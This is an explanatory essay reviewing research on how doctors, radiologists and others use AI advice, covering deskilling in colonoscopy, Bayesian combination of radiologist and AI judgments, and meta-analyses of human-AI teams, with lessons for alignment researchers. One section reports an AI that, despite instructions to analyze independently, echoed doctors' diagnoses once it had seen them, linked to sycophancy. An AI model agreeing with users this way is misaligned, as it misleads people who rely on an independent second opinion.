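The nudge has two parts. The top of the screen shows how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical test sets, as a reminder that it can be wrong. Beside each recommendation is a colored signal. To set the color, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the system averages the ratings:

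- Red means that the average is below ChatGPT's stated accuracy.
- Orange means that it is above the stated accuracy but below 100%.
- Green means that all three models gave 100%.

Suppose the stated accuracy is 90%. Ratings of 80%, 85% and 90% average 85%, so the signal is red. Ratings of 90%, 95% and 100% average 95%, so the signal is orange.

A useful signal has to raise q0, the share of wrong recommendations that doctors correct, without lowering q1 by much. Whether it does depends on how often it turns red for right recommendations. Suppose it turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones. In an experiment where half of the recommendations are wrong, 80% of the red signals are justified. If only 5% of recommendations are wrong, as might happen in ordinary use, 100 recommendations produce about 4 justified red signals and 19 false alarms. Doctors would be right to overrule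 most of the red signals, and might stop paying attention to them.

The stated accuracy is ChatGPT's average on a standard test set, but in this experiment half of its recommendations are wrong. If the screen shows 90%, the reminder could make doctors trust ChatGPT more than they should. Any benefit would then have to come from the colored signal.

Planted errors may also be easier for the three models to detect than natural ones. GPT-5.1, one of the judges, has a clear chance of picking up changes to an answer like one it would give. It seems less likely to flag its own mistakes, and the other two models may make some of the same ones. A signal that performs well on planted errors could therefore show orange or green beside a mistake that ChatGPT made on its own.

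An alignment researcher who wanted a similar signal would first need to know the model's accuracy on the task. For some tasks, the researcher could measure it. If they checked 100 randomly chosen experiment summaries against the data and found 5 wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 2% and 11%. But nobody can check in advance whether a safety result will hold for the next model. Other models could rate their confidence in such a claim, but the researcher could not know how often claims rated 85% turn out to be true, or where to set the threshold for red.

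### Forcing a first judgment

Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to do this, which they call cognitive forcing functions. The first made people commit to an answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, the second made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third hid it until they asked for it.

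The 199 participants, members of the public recruited online, looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations, but misidentified the highest-carbohydrate ingredient on a quarter of the questions.

| Chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
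|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| On all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong suggestions. Overall accuracy barely changed, which suggests that people also used good suggestions slightly less. The table implies that accuracy when the AI was right (q1) was about 72% when the suggestion appeared at once and 67% with forcing. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so that small loss offset most of the 19-point gain in accuracy when it was wrong (q0).

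The three designs did about equally well, so the experiment does not show that committing to an answer works better than a short delay. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to rate the designs under which they caught fewer of the AI's errors higher. This is a problem for anyone who picks research tools by how pleasant they are to use.

### When the doctor goes first, the AI may follow

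Everett and colleagues varied when doctors saw an AI's advice. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other first answered without AI, then gave the AI the case and their answers, and could revise those answers after reading its response. All the doctors had heard that the AI could make mistakes.

Doctors who saw the AI first scored 85%, and those who answered before seeing it scored 82%. That difference could be chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

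Forming an opinion first may still be useful, but it should help mainly when the AI is wrong. Nobody planted errors in this trial, and the AI alone scored 87%, so doctors who deferred to it more would usually have done better. Even so, consulting the AI sometimes seemed to do harm. Among doctors who answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI but fell in 12.

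The order of advice affected the AI as well. Its instructions were to analyze each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. To check whether it had, the researchers took 29 cases from each group and compared the AI's supposedly independent list of diagnoses with the lists that doctors had written in the answer-first group. The AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen the doctor's answers and in 3% when it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

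Everett and colleagues connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Developers train models partly on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. In the answer-first group, 97% of the doctors said the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their own list of diagnoses. Some of that confidence probably came from seeing their own ideas repeated back to them.

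A second opinion is most useful when it can disagree with the first, and a model that has read the first opinion is less likely to disagree. The AI could still add diagnoses, because it listed five and the doctors gave only three. The overlap figures also don't show whether its first choice changed.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examines the same influence in simulated conversations, including ones where the model starts with the right diagnosis and the clinician argues for a wrong one. As the title indicates, the clinician's input can lead the model towards a good answer or away from one. So if a model changes its answer after an objection, that does not prove the objection was correct.

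A doctor could avoid much of this by writing down an answer first, then giving the AI only the case in a new conversation and comparing the two answers. The same procedure would work for a researcher interpreting an experiment, as long as the question doesn't reveal the result they hope for. "Why does this training method reduce deception?" assumes that the method does reduce deception, and the model may well give reasons for that conclusion whether or not the data support it.

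## Endoscopists working without AI after months of using it

The mammography and chatbot trials measured how well doctors judge with AI. The best clinical evidence on how well they judge without it after a period of using it comes from colonoscopy.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera on a flexible tube to the far end of the large intestine, then slowly pulls it back while watching the lining on a screen. The endoscopist looks mainly for adenomas, which are growths that can become cancer, and can usually remove them during the examination. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates tend to get fewer cancers later, so clinics treat the rate as a measure of quality.

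A single colonoscopy misses about a quarter of adenomas, according to *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025). Some never come into view, and others appear on the screen but the endoscopist doesn't recognize them. AI mainly helps with recognition, by analyzing the video during the examination and drawing a green box around anything that looks like a polyp (any growth on the colon's lining). The endoscopist still has to steer the camera to show the whole lining. The review *Colorectal Cancer* cites a meta-analysis of 28 randomized trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 20% in relative terms.

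### Four Polish clinics

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four clinics in Poland that introduced such a system in late 2021. The clinics were taking part in a randomized trial of AI in cancer screening, so from then on the system was on or off depending on the date. The study compared roughly the three months before AI arrived with the three months after, leaving out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic while people got used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

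| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The main result is that, across the 1,443 examinations without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) once the endoscopists had started using AI on other days. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

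A comment published alongside the study called it "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling" (Healthcare in Europe, 2025). The researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". They were more cautious a few months later in their reply to letters about the study, which they described as a way to generate hypotheses. They wrote that the field needed better studies to determine whether the effect was genuine.

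### Whether AI caused the fall

The date of each examination determined whether the endoscopists used AI, so they did not skew the sample of patients examined without it by saving AI for difficult cases. However, this only makes the AI-on and AI-off patients comparable with each other. The main result compares patients from the autumn with patients from the winter, and patients were not randomly assigned to those seasons.

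The later patients were somewhat younger, with a median age of 59 rather than 62, and more of them were men. The larger share of men should have raised the detection rate slightly, because men have more adenomas. Age matters more than sex, and the endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but only 14.8% of younger ones. For age to explain a 6-point fall, the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points (6.0/20.8), and the medians suggest a much smaller shift. The rate also fell for every category of referral, so a change in the mix of categories can't explain it either. But patients within a category may still have changed, and the reason for referral was unknown for 37% of patients.

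The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that the heavier workload may have left doctors hurried or tired. But the increase came mainly from Poland suspending its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The study counted only diagnostic examinations, so the endoscopists may have been no busier overall. The suspension seems a bigger problem than workload for the before-and-after comparison, because patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas than earlier patients with the same kind of referral.

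All four clinics introduced AI within three weeks of each other, and the study had no clinic without AI for comparison. Anything else that changed that winter, such as staffing or the seasonal pattern of referrals, would therefore look like an effect of AI.

The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% before AI arrived, although that difference could be chance. If the patients had been the same as before and AI had worked as well as in the randomized trials, the rate should have been about 34% (28.4% × 1.2). If the new patients had fewer adenomas, detection would fall both with and without AI, with AI making up part of the difference. The results roughly fit that pattern. Deskilling could also produce it if the endoscopists searched less carefully with AI on as well.

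Budzyń and colleagues favor deskilling as the explanation, and point out that it may also have exaggerated the benefit of AI in the randomized trials of colonoscopy. The same problem could have affected the Swedish mammography trial.

The average number of adenomas found in patients with at least one was 1.91 before the endoscopists used AI and 1.92 afterwards. This fits a change in patients slightly better than a decline in skill, because endoscopists who were overlooking more adenomas should also have found fewer in patients who had several. The estimate doesn't settle the matter, since the confidence interval allows for a change of about a third of an adenoma either way.

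The fall was also uneven. At one clinic the rate fell from 39.7% to 27.6%, while at another it barely moved, from 21.7% to 20.9%. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and for the 14 male ones from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. If those five women had kept their earlier rate, the overall figure after AI would have been about 26.4% instead of 22.4%. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women so much more, and the researchers warn against reading much into small subgroups. Still, a handful of people account for much of the result, and the confidence interval for the 6-point fall was calculated as if the examinations were independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

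*Artificial intelligence-aided colonoscopy does not increase cancer detection* (Gotkine, 2022) describes an Israeli study of 30 gastroenterologists whose adenoma detection rate was lower in the six months after AI was introduced, even though they were using it. Either AI made those doctors worse while it was on, which most randomized trials contradict, or something else changed at the hospital. AI may well have caused part of the fall in Poland, but we can't tell how much from a before-and-after comparison.

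### Lost skill and lowered vigilance

If the fall was real and AI caused it, the endoscopists might have become less able to recognize an adenoma, or they might have been just as able but searched less carefully. Only a loss of ability is deskilling in the strict sense. If they were searching less carefully, a clinic might fix that by reminding them when the AI is off.

Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and the numbers support this. The 734 examinations with AI come to about 39 per endoscopist. Even with the excluded early examinations and any screening work added, that is very few compared with the 2,000 or more that each had already performed. They also kept practicing without AI on about half of their diagnostic cases. When Budzyń and colleagues discuss whether the passage of time could have affected the result, they argue that such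 experienced people were unlikely to change much in a short period, which would also make a rapid loss of skill unlikely.

The researchers' own explanation is closer to lowered vigilance. They suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using AI. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in a letter about the study, interpret this as a sign that endoscopists wait for the AI's boxes instead of searching for polyps. But the reduced eye movement was recorded with the AI on, so it doesn't show that the habit persists once the AI is off.

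Another letter, by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, describes a third possibility, which they call skill reallocation. Endoscopists who trust AI to spot polyps may shift their effort to other tasks, such as exposing more of the lining or judging which growths matter. That could be worthwhile while the AI is on. The Polish data show no benefit from it, though the study did not measure most of these other tasks. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy, which matters more for patients, stayed almost the same (0.062 before exposure to AI and 0.063 after).

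Some measurements could tell lost skill from lowered vigilance:

| Measurement | If skill was lost | If vigilance fell |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing polyps in short video clips, when told to look hard | Worse than before AI | As good as before AI |
| Eye movements and inspection time on days without AI | Little change | Narrower or quicker search |
| Detection after AI is removed for good | Slow recovery, with practice | Quick recovery |
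| Detection after further months of AI use | Keeps falling | Falls early, then levels off |

The Polish study had none of these, not even the time that endoscopists spent withdrawing the camera. Only the video clips would rule out a change in patients, because the same clips can be used every time. A more direct check on live examinations is to have a second endoscopist examine the same patient straight afterwards and count what the first one missed.

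Alignment teams could do something similar fairly easily by planting known bugs in experiment code, asking researchers to review it without AI every few months, and recording how long each review takes. If someone misses more bugs but spends half as long looking, it would be worth asking them to slow down before concluding that they have lost the skill.

### Norway and Japan

Two later studies followed endoscopists for longer, and neither found a decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 Norwegian endoscopists perform a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

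| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. For the experienced group, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one (0.69) would fall outside that range.

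Both studies may be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once endoscopists stop using AI. Such a recovery would fit lowered vigilance better than lost skill. But the Norwegian study could also have missed the kind of decline seen in Poland. It left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, and the ones the Polish endoscopists missed may well have been small, since they found as many advanced adenomas as before.

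The figures for the seven inexperienced endoscopists are harder to interpret. Their examinations in the first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average. They should have improved with practice over that time, so a flat result after adjusting for differences between patients could hide a loss of skill. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

The Japanese study is a closer match for the Polish one because its endoscopists switched between working with and without AI throughout. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one hospital for three years, with AI installed in half of its examination rooms. It compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI to 2,356 without, matching the patients on measured characteristics. In the examinations without AI, endoscopists whose detection rate started at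 25% or more kept improving, and the others stayed about the same.

Three years should have been long enough to notice if occasional AI use reliably made people less vigilant without it. But people could also have improved for other reasons in that time, which could have hidden a loss. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, treats it as robust evidence against deskilling, but acknowledges that developers of the AI system were among the researchers. The editorial also wrongly attributes the Polish decline especially to less experienced endoscopists, because all 19 were veterans.

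Detection rates can also stay high while doctors miss the most serious growths. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East note that the Japanese endoscopists found more invasive cancers without AI than with it. They suggest that the boxes may distract endoscopists with trivial growths. *Reply to Henry and East* gives the counts as 31 without AI and 16 with it, and argues that cancers averaging 2 cm across are too large for AI to make much difference, so the two groups of patients probably differed in some way that the matching did not account for. This explanation seems likelier, but it also weakens the study's reassuring result, which relies on the same matching.

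### Trainees who learn with AI

*Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* calls it never-skilling when trainees fail to develop a skill because AI spares them the effort of working out a diagnosis. This concern is common in recent medical writing. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, for example, warns that overreliance on AI may be especially harmful early in a career, when doctors learn mostly by doing.

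The one colonoscopy study that tested trainees after they had learned with AI found the opposite. Orzeszko and colleagues compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, each over at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. They looked at the first 1,000 examinations each person performed after training, all without AI.

| | Trained with AI | Trained without AI |
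|---|---|---|
| Adenoma detection rate | 35.5% | 30.3% |
| Sessile lesions found | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| Typical time withdrawing the camera | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |

The gain in sessile lesions, which are flat and hard to see, is notable because Levartovsky and Kopylov had worried that AI would leave trainees worse at finding growths like these, and the Polish study did not count most of them. The extra minute also suggests better vigilance. Orzeszko and colleagues think frequent alerts during training taught people to inspect the lining more thoroughly. The trainees used the same AI system as the veterans in Budzyń's study, so its on-screen boxes may encourage careful searching in people who are still forming habits but discourage it in those with established ones.

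Six trainees are a small basis for that conclusion. The 6,000 patients make the averages precise, but the three trainees with AI might have done better anyway. Orzeszko and colleagues did not assign trainees to the groups at random, and they cite earlier research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%. Given that range, a 5-point difference between two groups of three could easily come from who was in each group. About 38% of the withdrawal times were also missing.

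Learning with this kind of AI may be unusually easy. The trainee still steers the camera and watches the screen, and the box appears while the growth is in view, so the trainee learns a little from each alert about what to look for. A supervisor is present, and a laboratory later examines the tissue to confirm what it was. A chatbot that supplies a finished diagnosis leaves the trainee much less to practice. This difference also matters in experiments with programmers learning to code with AI.

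### Worry, evidence and remedies

Concern about deskilling is much stronger than the evidence for it. In a survey described in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* found similar concern among lung specialists in ten countries, but cautions that it measured perceptions, not performance. Skitka's students misjudged how reliable their flight aid was, so people's impressions of how AI affects them may also be inaccurate. Sánchez concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is, but on this point his review discusses only the Polish study, not the two later ones.

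The usual proposal is regular practice without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling it for working doctors and tracking performance with and without AI separately, while Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend it for trainees. Tracking would be useful whatever the cause of the Polish result, because a clinic that only records its overall detection rate can't see a decline on the days without AI. The case for scheduled practice is weaker, because the Polish endoscopists already worked without AI on many days, and if their decline was real, that practice did not prevent it. Scheduled practice might still help against a slow loss of skill over years, which no study has tested in people who use AI all the time.

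Some doctors think that losing certain skills is acceptable. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon quoted in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), used to worry that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they no longer need to, because newer techniques can deal with many of those complications. This argument works when the technology also handles the emergencies that the old skill was for, but it is less convincing when people use the skill to catch the technology's own mistakes. A better AI would miss fewer adenomas, but endoscopists would still have to find the remaining ones without its help.

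## Radiologists combining their own reading with an AI's probability

If a doctor and an AI make different mistakes, the two together should be able to do better than either alone. None of the chatbot trials found this, and it is hard to tell why, because a chatbot's answer mixes a diagnosis with reasons, citations and a confident tone. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists only a probability from an AI. This let the researchers estimate how much each radiologist should have revised their own assessment in response, and compare that with how much they did revise it.

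### An experiment with 227 radiologists

The 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. They read some X-rays with no other information, some with the patient's history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), some with the AI's probabilities, and some with both. For each condition, they used a slider to rate how likely it was and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Sixty-eight of the radiologists read the same patients' X-rays both with and without the AI.

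The AI, called CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and had no access to patients' histories. Before starting, the radiologists learned how accurate it was and looked at 50 example cases with its output.

Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average judgment of five experienced chest radiologists. The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

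The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists could see its probabilities, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, so they were not ignoring it. But on average, their estimates were no closer to the panel's verdict. Seeing the patient's history reduced their average error by 4%, although part of this gain may exist because the panel had seen the history too. Offering some radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, so carelessness probably doesn't explain why the AI's probabilities failed to help.

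The AI's average effect was close to zero because gains and losses canceled out. Its probabilities helped when they were near zero, meaning the condition was very unlikely, and did harm when they were in the middle of the range. A person who combined evidence correctly would not do worse on average after seeing an uncertain probability, since they could always ignore it.

### Counting the same shadow twice

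Bayes' rule is the correct way to combine two pieces of evidence, and it is easiest to apply to odds. Suppose a patient comes from a group in which 10% have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist finds the patient's X-ray suspicious, and the AI flags it.

How much each of these is worth depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the sign is in patients with the disease than in patients without it. Say the ratio is 3 for the radiologist's suspicion and 4 for the AI's flag. If the two are independent, we can multiply them:

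odds = 1/9 × 3 × 4 = 12/9

probability = 12/(12 + 9) = 57%

"Independent" here means that among patients who have the disease, the AI is no more likely to flag those the radiologist suspects than the others, and that the same is true among patients who don't have it.

That is unlikely when both are looking at the same image. Suppose the AI flags every X-ray with a certain shadow and no others, and that the radiologist is reacting to the same shadow less reliably, suspecting 88% of the patients who have it and 8% of those who don't. In 1,000 patients, the numbers would be roughly as follows:

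| | With the disease (100) | Without it (900) | Chance of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist suspicious | 72 | 216 | 25% |
| AI flags the X-ray | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Both, if independent | 58 | 43 | 57% |
| Both, if they rest on the same shadow | 70 | 158 | 31% |

The chance of disease is now 31% instead of 57%, the same as it would be from the AI's flag alone (odds of 1/9 × 4 = 4/9). The flag is still slightly useful to the radiologist, because it confirms that the shadow is really there. But among the patients the radiologist already suspects, the AI flags 70 of the 72 with the disease and 158 of the 216 without it, so the flag's likelihood ratio drops from 4 to about 1.3.

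Many real cases will lie in between. If the AI's flag still had a likelihood ratio of 2 after allowing for what the radiologist had seen, the chance of disease would be 40%. The radiologist needs this reduced ratio to update correctly, but it depends on the individual radiologist, so a developer's accuracy figures would normally give only the original ratio of 4.

The same thing can happen with a transcript. If a researcher suspects deception because of one strange sentence, and a model flags the transcript because of the same sentence, their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

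### What the radiologists did instead

Agarwal and colleagues compared three models of how the radiologists changed their estimates. In the one that fitted best,

log(odds with AI) = 0.88 × log(own odds) + 0.26 × log(AI's likelihood ratio)

where the AI's likelihood ratio ignores whatever the radiologist has already seen. Someone following Bayes' rule would have 1 in place of both 0.88 and 0.26, and would use the reduced likelihood ratio.

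The radiologists therefore made two mistakes. They gave the AI's probability much less weight than their own reading, and they treated the two as independent.

In the example above, these two mistakes partly offset each other. The radiologist's own odds are 1 to 3, so the formula gives

odds = (1/3)^0.88 × 4^0.26 = 0.38 × 1.43 = 0.55

or a 35% chance of disease. That is much too low if the two signs are independent (57%) but slightly too high if both rest on the same shadow (31%).

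In other cases the second mistake can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance of disease at 50%, while the AI gives 30%. Since only 10% of such patients have the disease, the AI's 30% looks like evidence for it, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. A radiologist who updated by the formula would raise their estimate to 59%. But if the AI usually gives more than 30% when a shadow like this means disease, the radiologist should have lowered it.

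Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by what would happen if a radiologist treated the AI as independent, then measured what seeing the AI did in each group:

| A radiologist who treats the AI as independent would move | Share of readings | Observed change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| In the right direction, and not too far | 25% | −9.5 points |
| In the right direction, but too far | 52% | +3.2 points |
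| In the wrong direction | 23% | +4.2 points |

Weighted by their share of the readings, the changes add up to an increase in error of about 0.2 points, which is why the AI seemed to make no difference on average.

The harm comes from radiologists treating evidence they share with the AI as new. Underweighting the AI would not have caused it alone, because a radiologist who made only that mistake would adjust in the right direction, but too little, and would still do better than without the AI.

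These radiologists gave the AI too little weight, while the mammogram readers very often followed wrong suggestions from an AI. The two findings are compatible, because someone who gives an AI the same modest weight in every case will use it too little when it is right and too much when it is wrong. Measures of overreliance count only the second error.

It is less certain that radiologists make these two mistakes than that the AI didn't help. The researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance, and it estimates what each radiologist had noticed from the probabilities they gave without the AI. The weights also describe a typical radiologist, and individuals varied.

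### Dividing the cases

If people combine evidence badly, it may be better not to make them combine it. Agarwal and colleagues used the AI's probability to work out who should read each X-ray for cloudy areas in the lungs. They assumed a radiologist costs $10 per patient and varied the cost of missing the condition.

If a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should read about half the cases, mostly the ones where the AI is uncertain, and usually without seeing its probability. Compared with having radiologists read everything unaided, the most accurate split would reduce costly errors and save $4.90 per patient. In the Swedish mammography trial, AI-supported screening also used a risk score to divide the work, but the radiologists could see the score.

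The argument for keeping radiologists and AI separate depends on the mistakes radiologists make. A radiologist who followed Bayes' rule should see the AI's probability in every case they read, and should read 79% of cases if a miss cost $10,000. If training could correct the two mistakes, the best arrangement would change. Agarwal and colleagues caution that their conclusion may not apply to generative AI (systems that produce text or images), which can explain its output and answer questions.

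A rule like this depends on measuring how accurate the AI is at each level of confidence. The researchers could do that because they had the panel's verdict on every patient. An alignment team usually has nothing equivalent. If it suspects that a model is hiding something, it also shouldn't use that model's confidence to choose which transcripts people read.

### Which radiologists gained

About 48% of the radiologists in the experiment did better with the AI. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) used data on 140 of the radiologists and 15 chest conditions to look for ways to predict who would do better.

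Error was the distance between a radiologist's probability and the panel's, on a scale from 0 to 100. Averaged over all 15 conditions, the AI's effect ranged from reducing one radiologist's error by 1.4 points to increasing another's by 1.3. These effects are modest compared with the unaided errors, which ranged from about 6 to 14 points. On the broader question of whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effects ranged from a reduction of 5.6 points to an increase of 8.9.

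Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, specialization in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not reliably predict which radiologists would gain from AI assistance. When they used all three to divide the radiologists into two groups, the group expected to gain more gained 0.07 points and the group expected to gain less gained 0.09.

Radiologists' unaided skill didn't reliably predict how much they gained from AI either. When the researchers measured both on the same patients, weaker radiologists appeared to benefit more. That comparison is misleading because someone who reads a set of X-rays badly through bad luck will probably do better on the same set next time, with or without AI. When the researchers measured skill on one set of patients and the gain on another, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. This effect, called regression to the mean,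 might also have affected the reanalysis of computer-aided detection in mammography.

Dratsch's mammogram experiment found that experience made a large difference in how well radiologists resisted wrong suggestions. Yu and colleagues instead measured the average effect over all cases, most of which had fairly accurate AI predictions. Experience could help with the AI's rare large errors without changing that average much.

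The AI's accuracy was a better predictor of whether its assistance helped. When its probability was within 20 points of the panel's, seeing it reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, seeing it increased their error by 17 points, although this happened in only 371 readings.

Radiologists with a better idea of their own accuracy do seem to gain more from the AI, according to *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026), which went back to the same experiment. This makes sense, because deciding when to defer requires knowing how often you are right yourself. A research team could measure this trait fairly easily by having people state their confidence before they learn the answer.

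Radiologists may also change how they use an AI over time, which a short experiment can't show. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system as it introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. Even so, some radiologists rejected half of the flags while others accepted nearly all. The radiologists might have learned how reliable the AI was, or they might have stopped checking it as carefully. We can't tell which from agreement rates alone. Patient mortality did not change.

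### A hundred experiments on people and AI

The same pattern appears outside radiology. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together, which is necessary to test whether the combination outperforms both. The tasks ranged from medical diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews.

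To compare such different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, an effect size that is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the usual spread of scores between people. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Person and AI together, compared with | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
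| The better of the two, when making decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, when creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, when the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. The gain in creating content could be due to chance, because it comes from only 34 of the 370 comparisons, but it did differ from the result for decisions by a statistically significant amount. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that writing or drawing often combines a part that needs human insight with a routine part that an AI can fill in. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between the two answers.

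The largest contrast in the table is between tasks where people alone were more accurate than the AI and tasks where they were less accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate it with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. The likely explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who do little better than guessing cannot.

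If that is right, improving the AI could eliminate a pair's complementarity even though the person is as skilled as before. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the experiments in which people outperformed the AI also differed in other ways. But it suggests that success with a weaker model is poor evidence that the same people will improve on a stronger one.

Only three of the 106 experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. In one of them, by Hemmer and colleagues, an AI estimated whether it or a person was more likely to classify each image correctly, and passed on the images that it estimated the person would handle better. This arrangement was 84% accurate, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. But in another of the three, people edited AI-written summaries, and the results were slightly worse than the summaries they wrote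 alone.

### Newer studies and newer models

The overall loss came mainly from the earlier experiments. A preprint of the same review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), breaks the comparison with the better of the two down by year:

| Year of publication | Effect size |
|---|---|
| 2020 | −0.56 |
| 2021 | −0.47 |
| 2022 | +0.01 |
| 2023 (to June) | +0.11 |

The figures for the last two years are not significantly different from zero. The researchers saw possible signs of progress, perhaps because people had started designing experiments with complementarity in mind.

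A larger update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. But in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the pairs did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Removing eight outlying experiments reduced the loss to 0.20. The interval overlaps with the one from the first review, so we can't conclude that pairs have got worse, but there is no sign of the improvement that the 2022 and 2023 figures suggested.

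The update found better results in studies where people and AI divided the work. This fits Agarwal's conclusion about X-rays, although the tasks in those studies may have been easier to divide.

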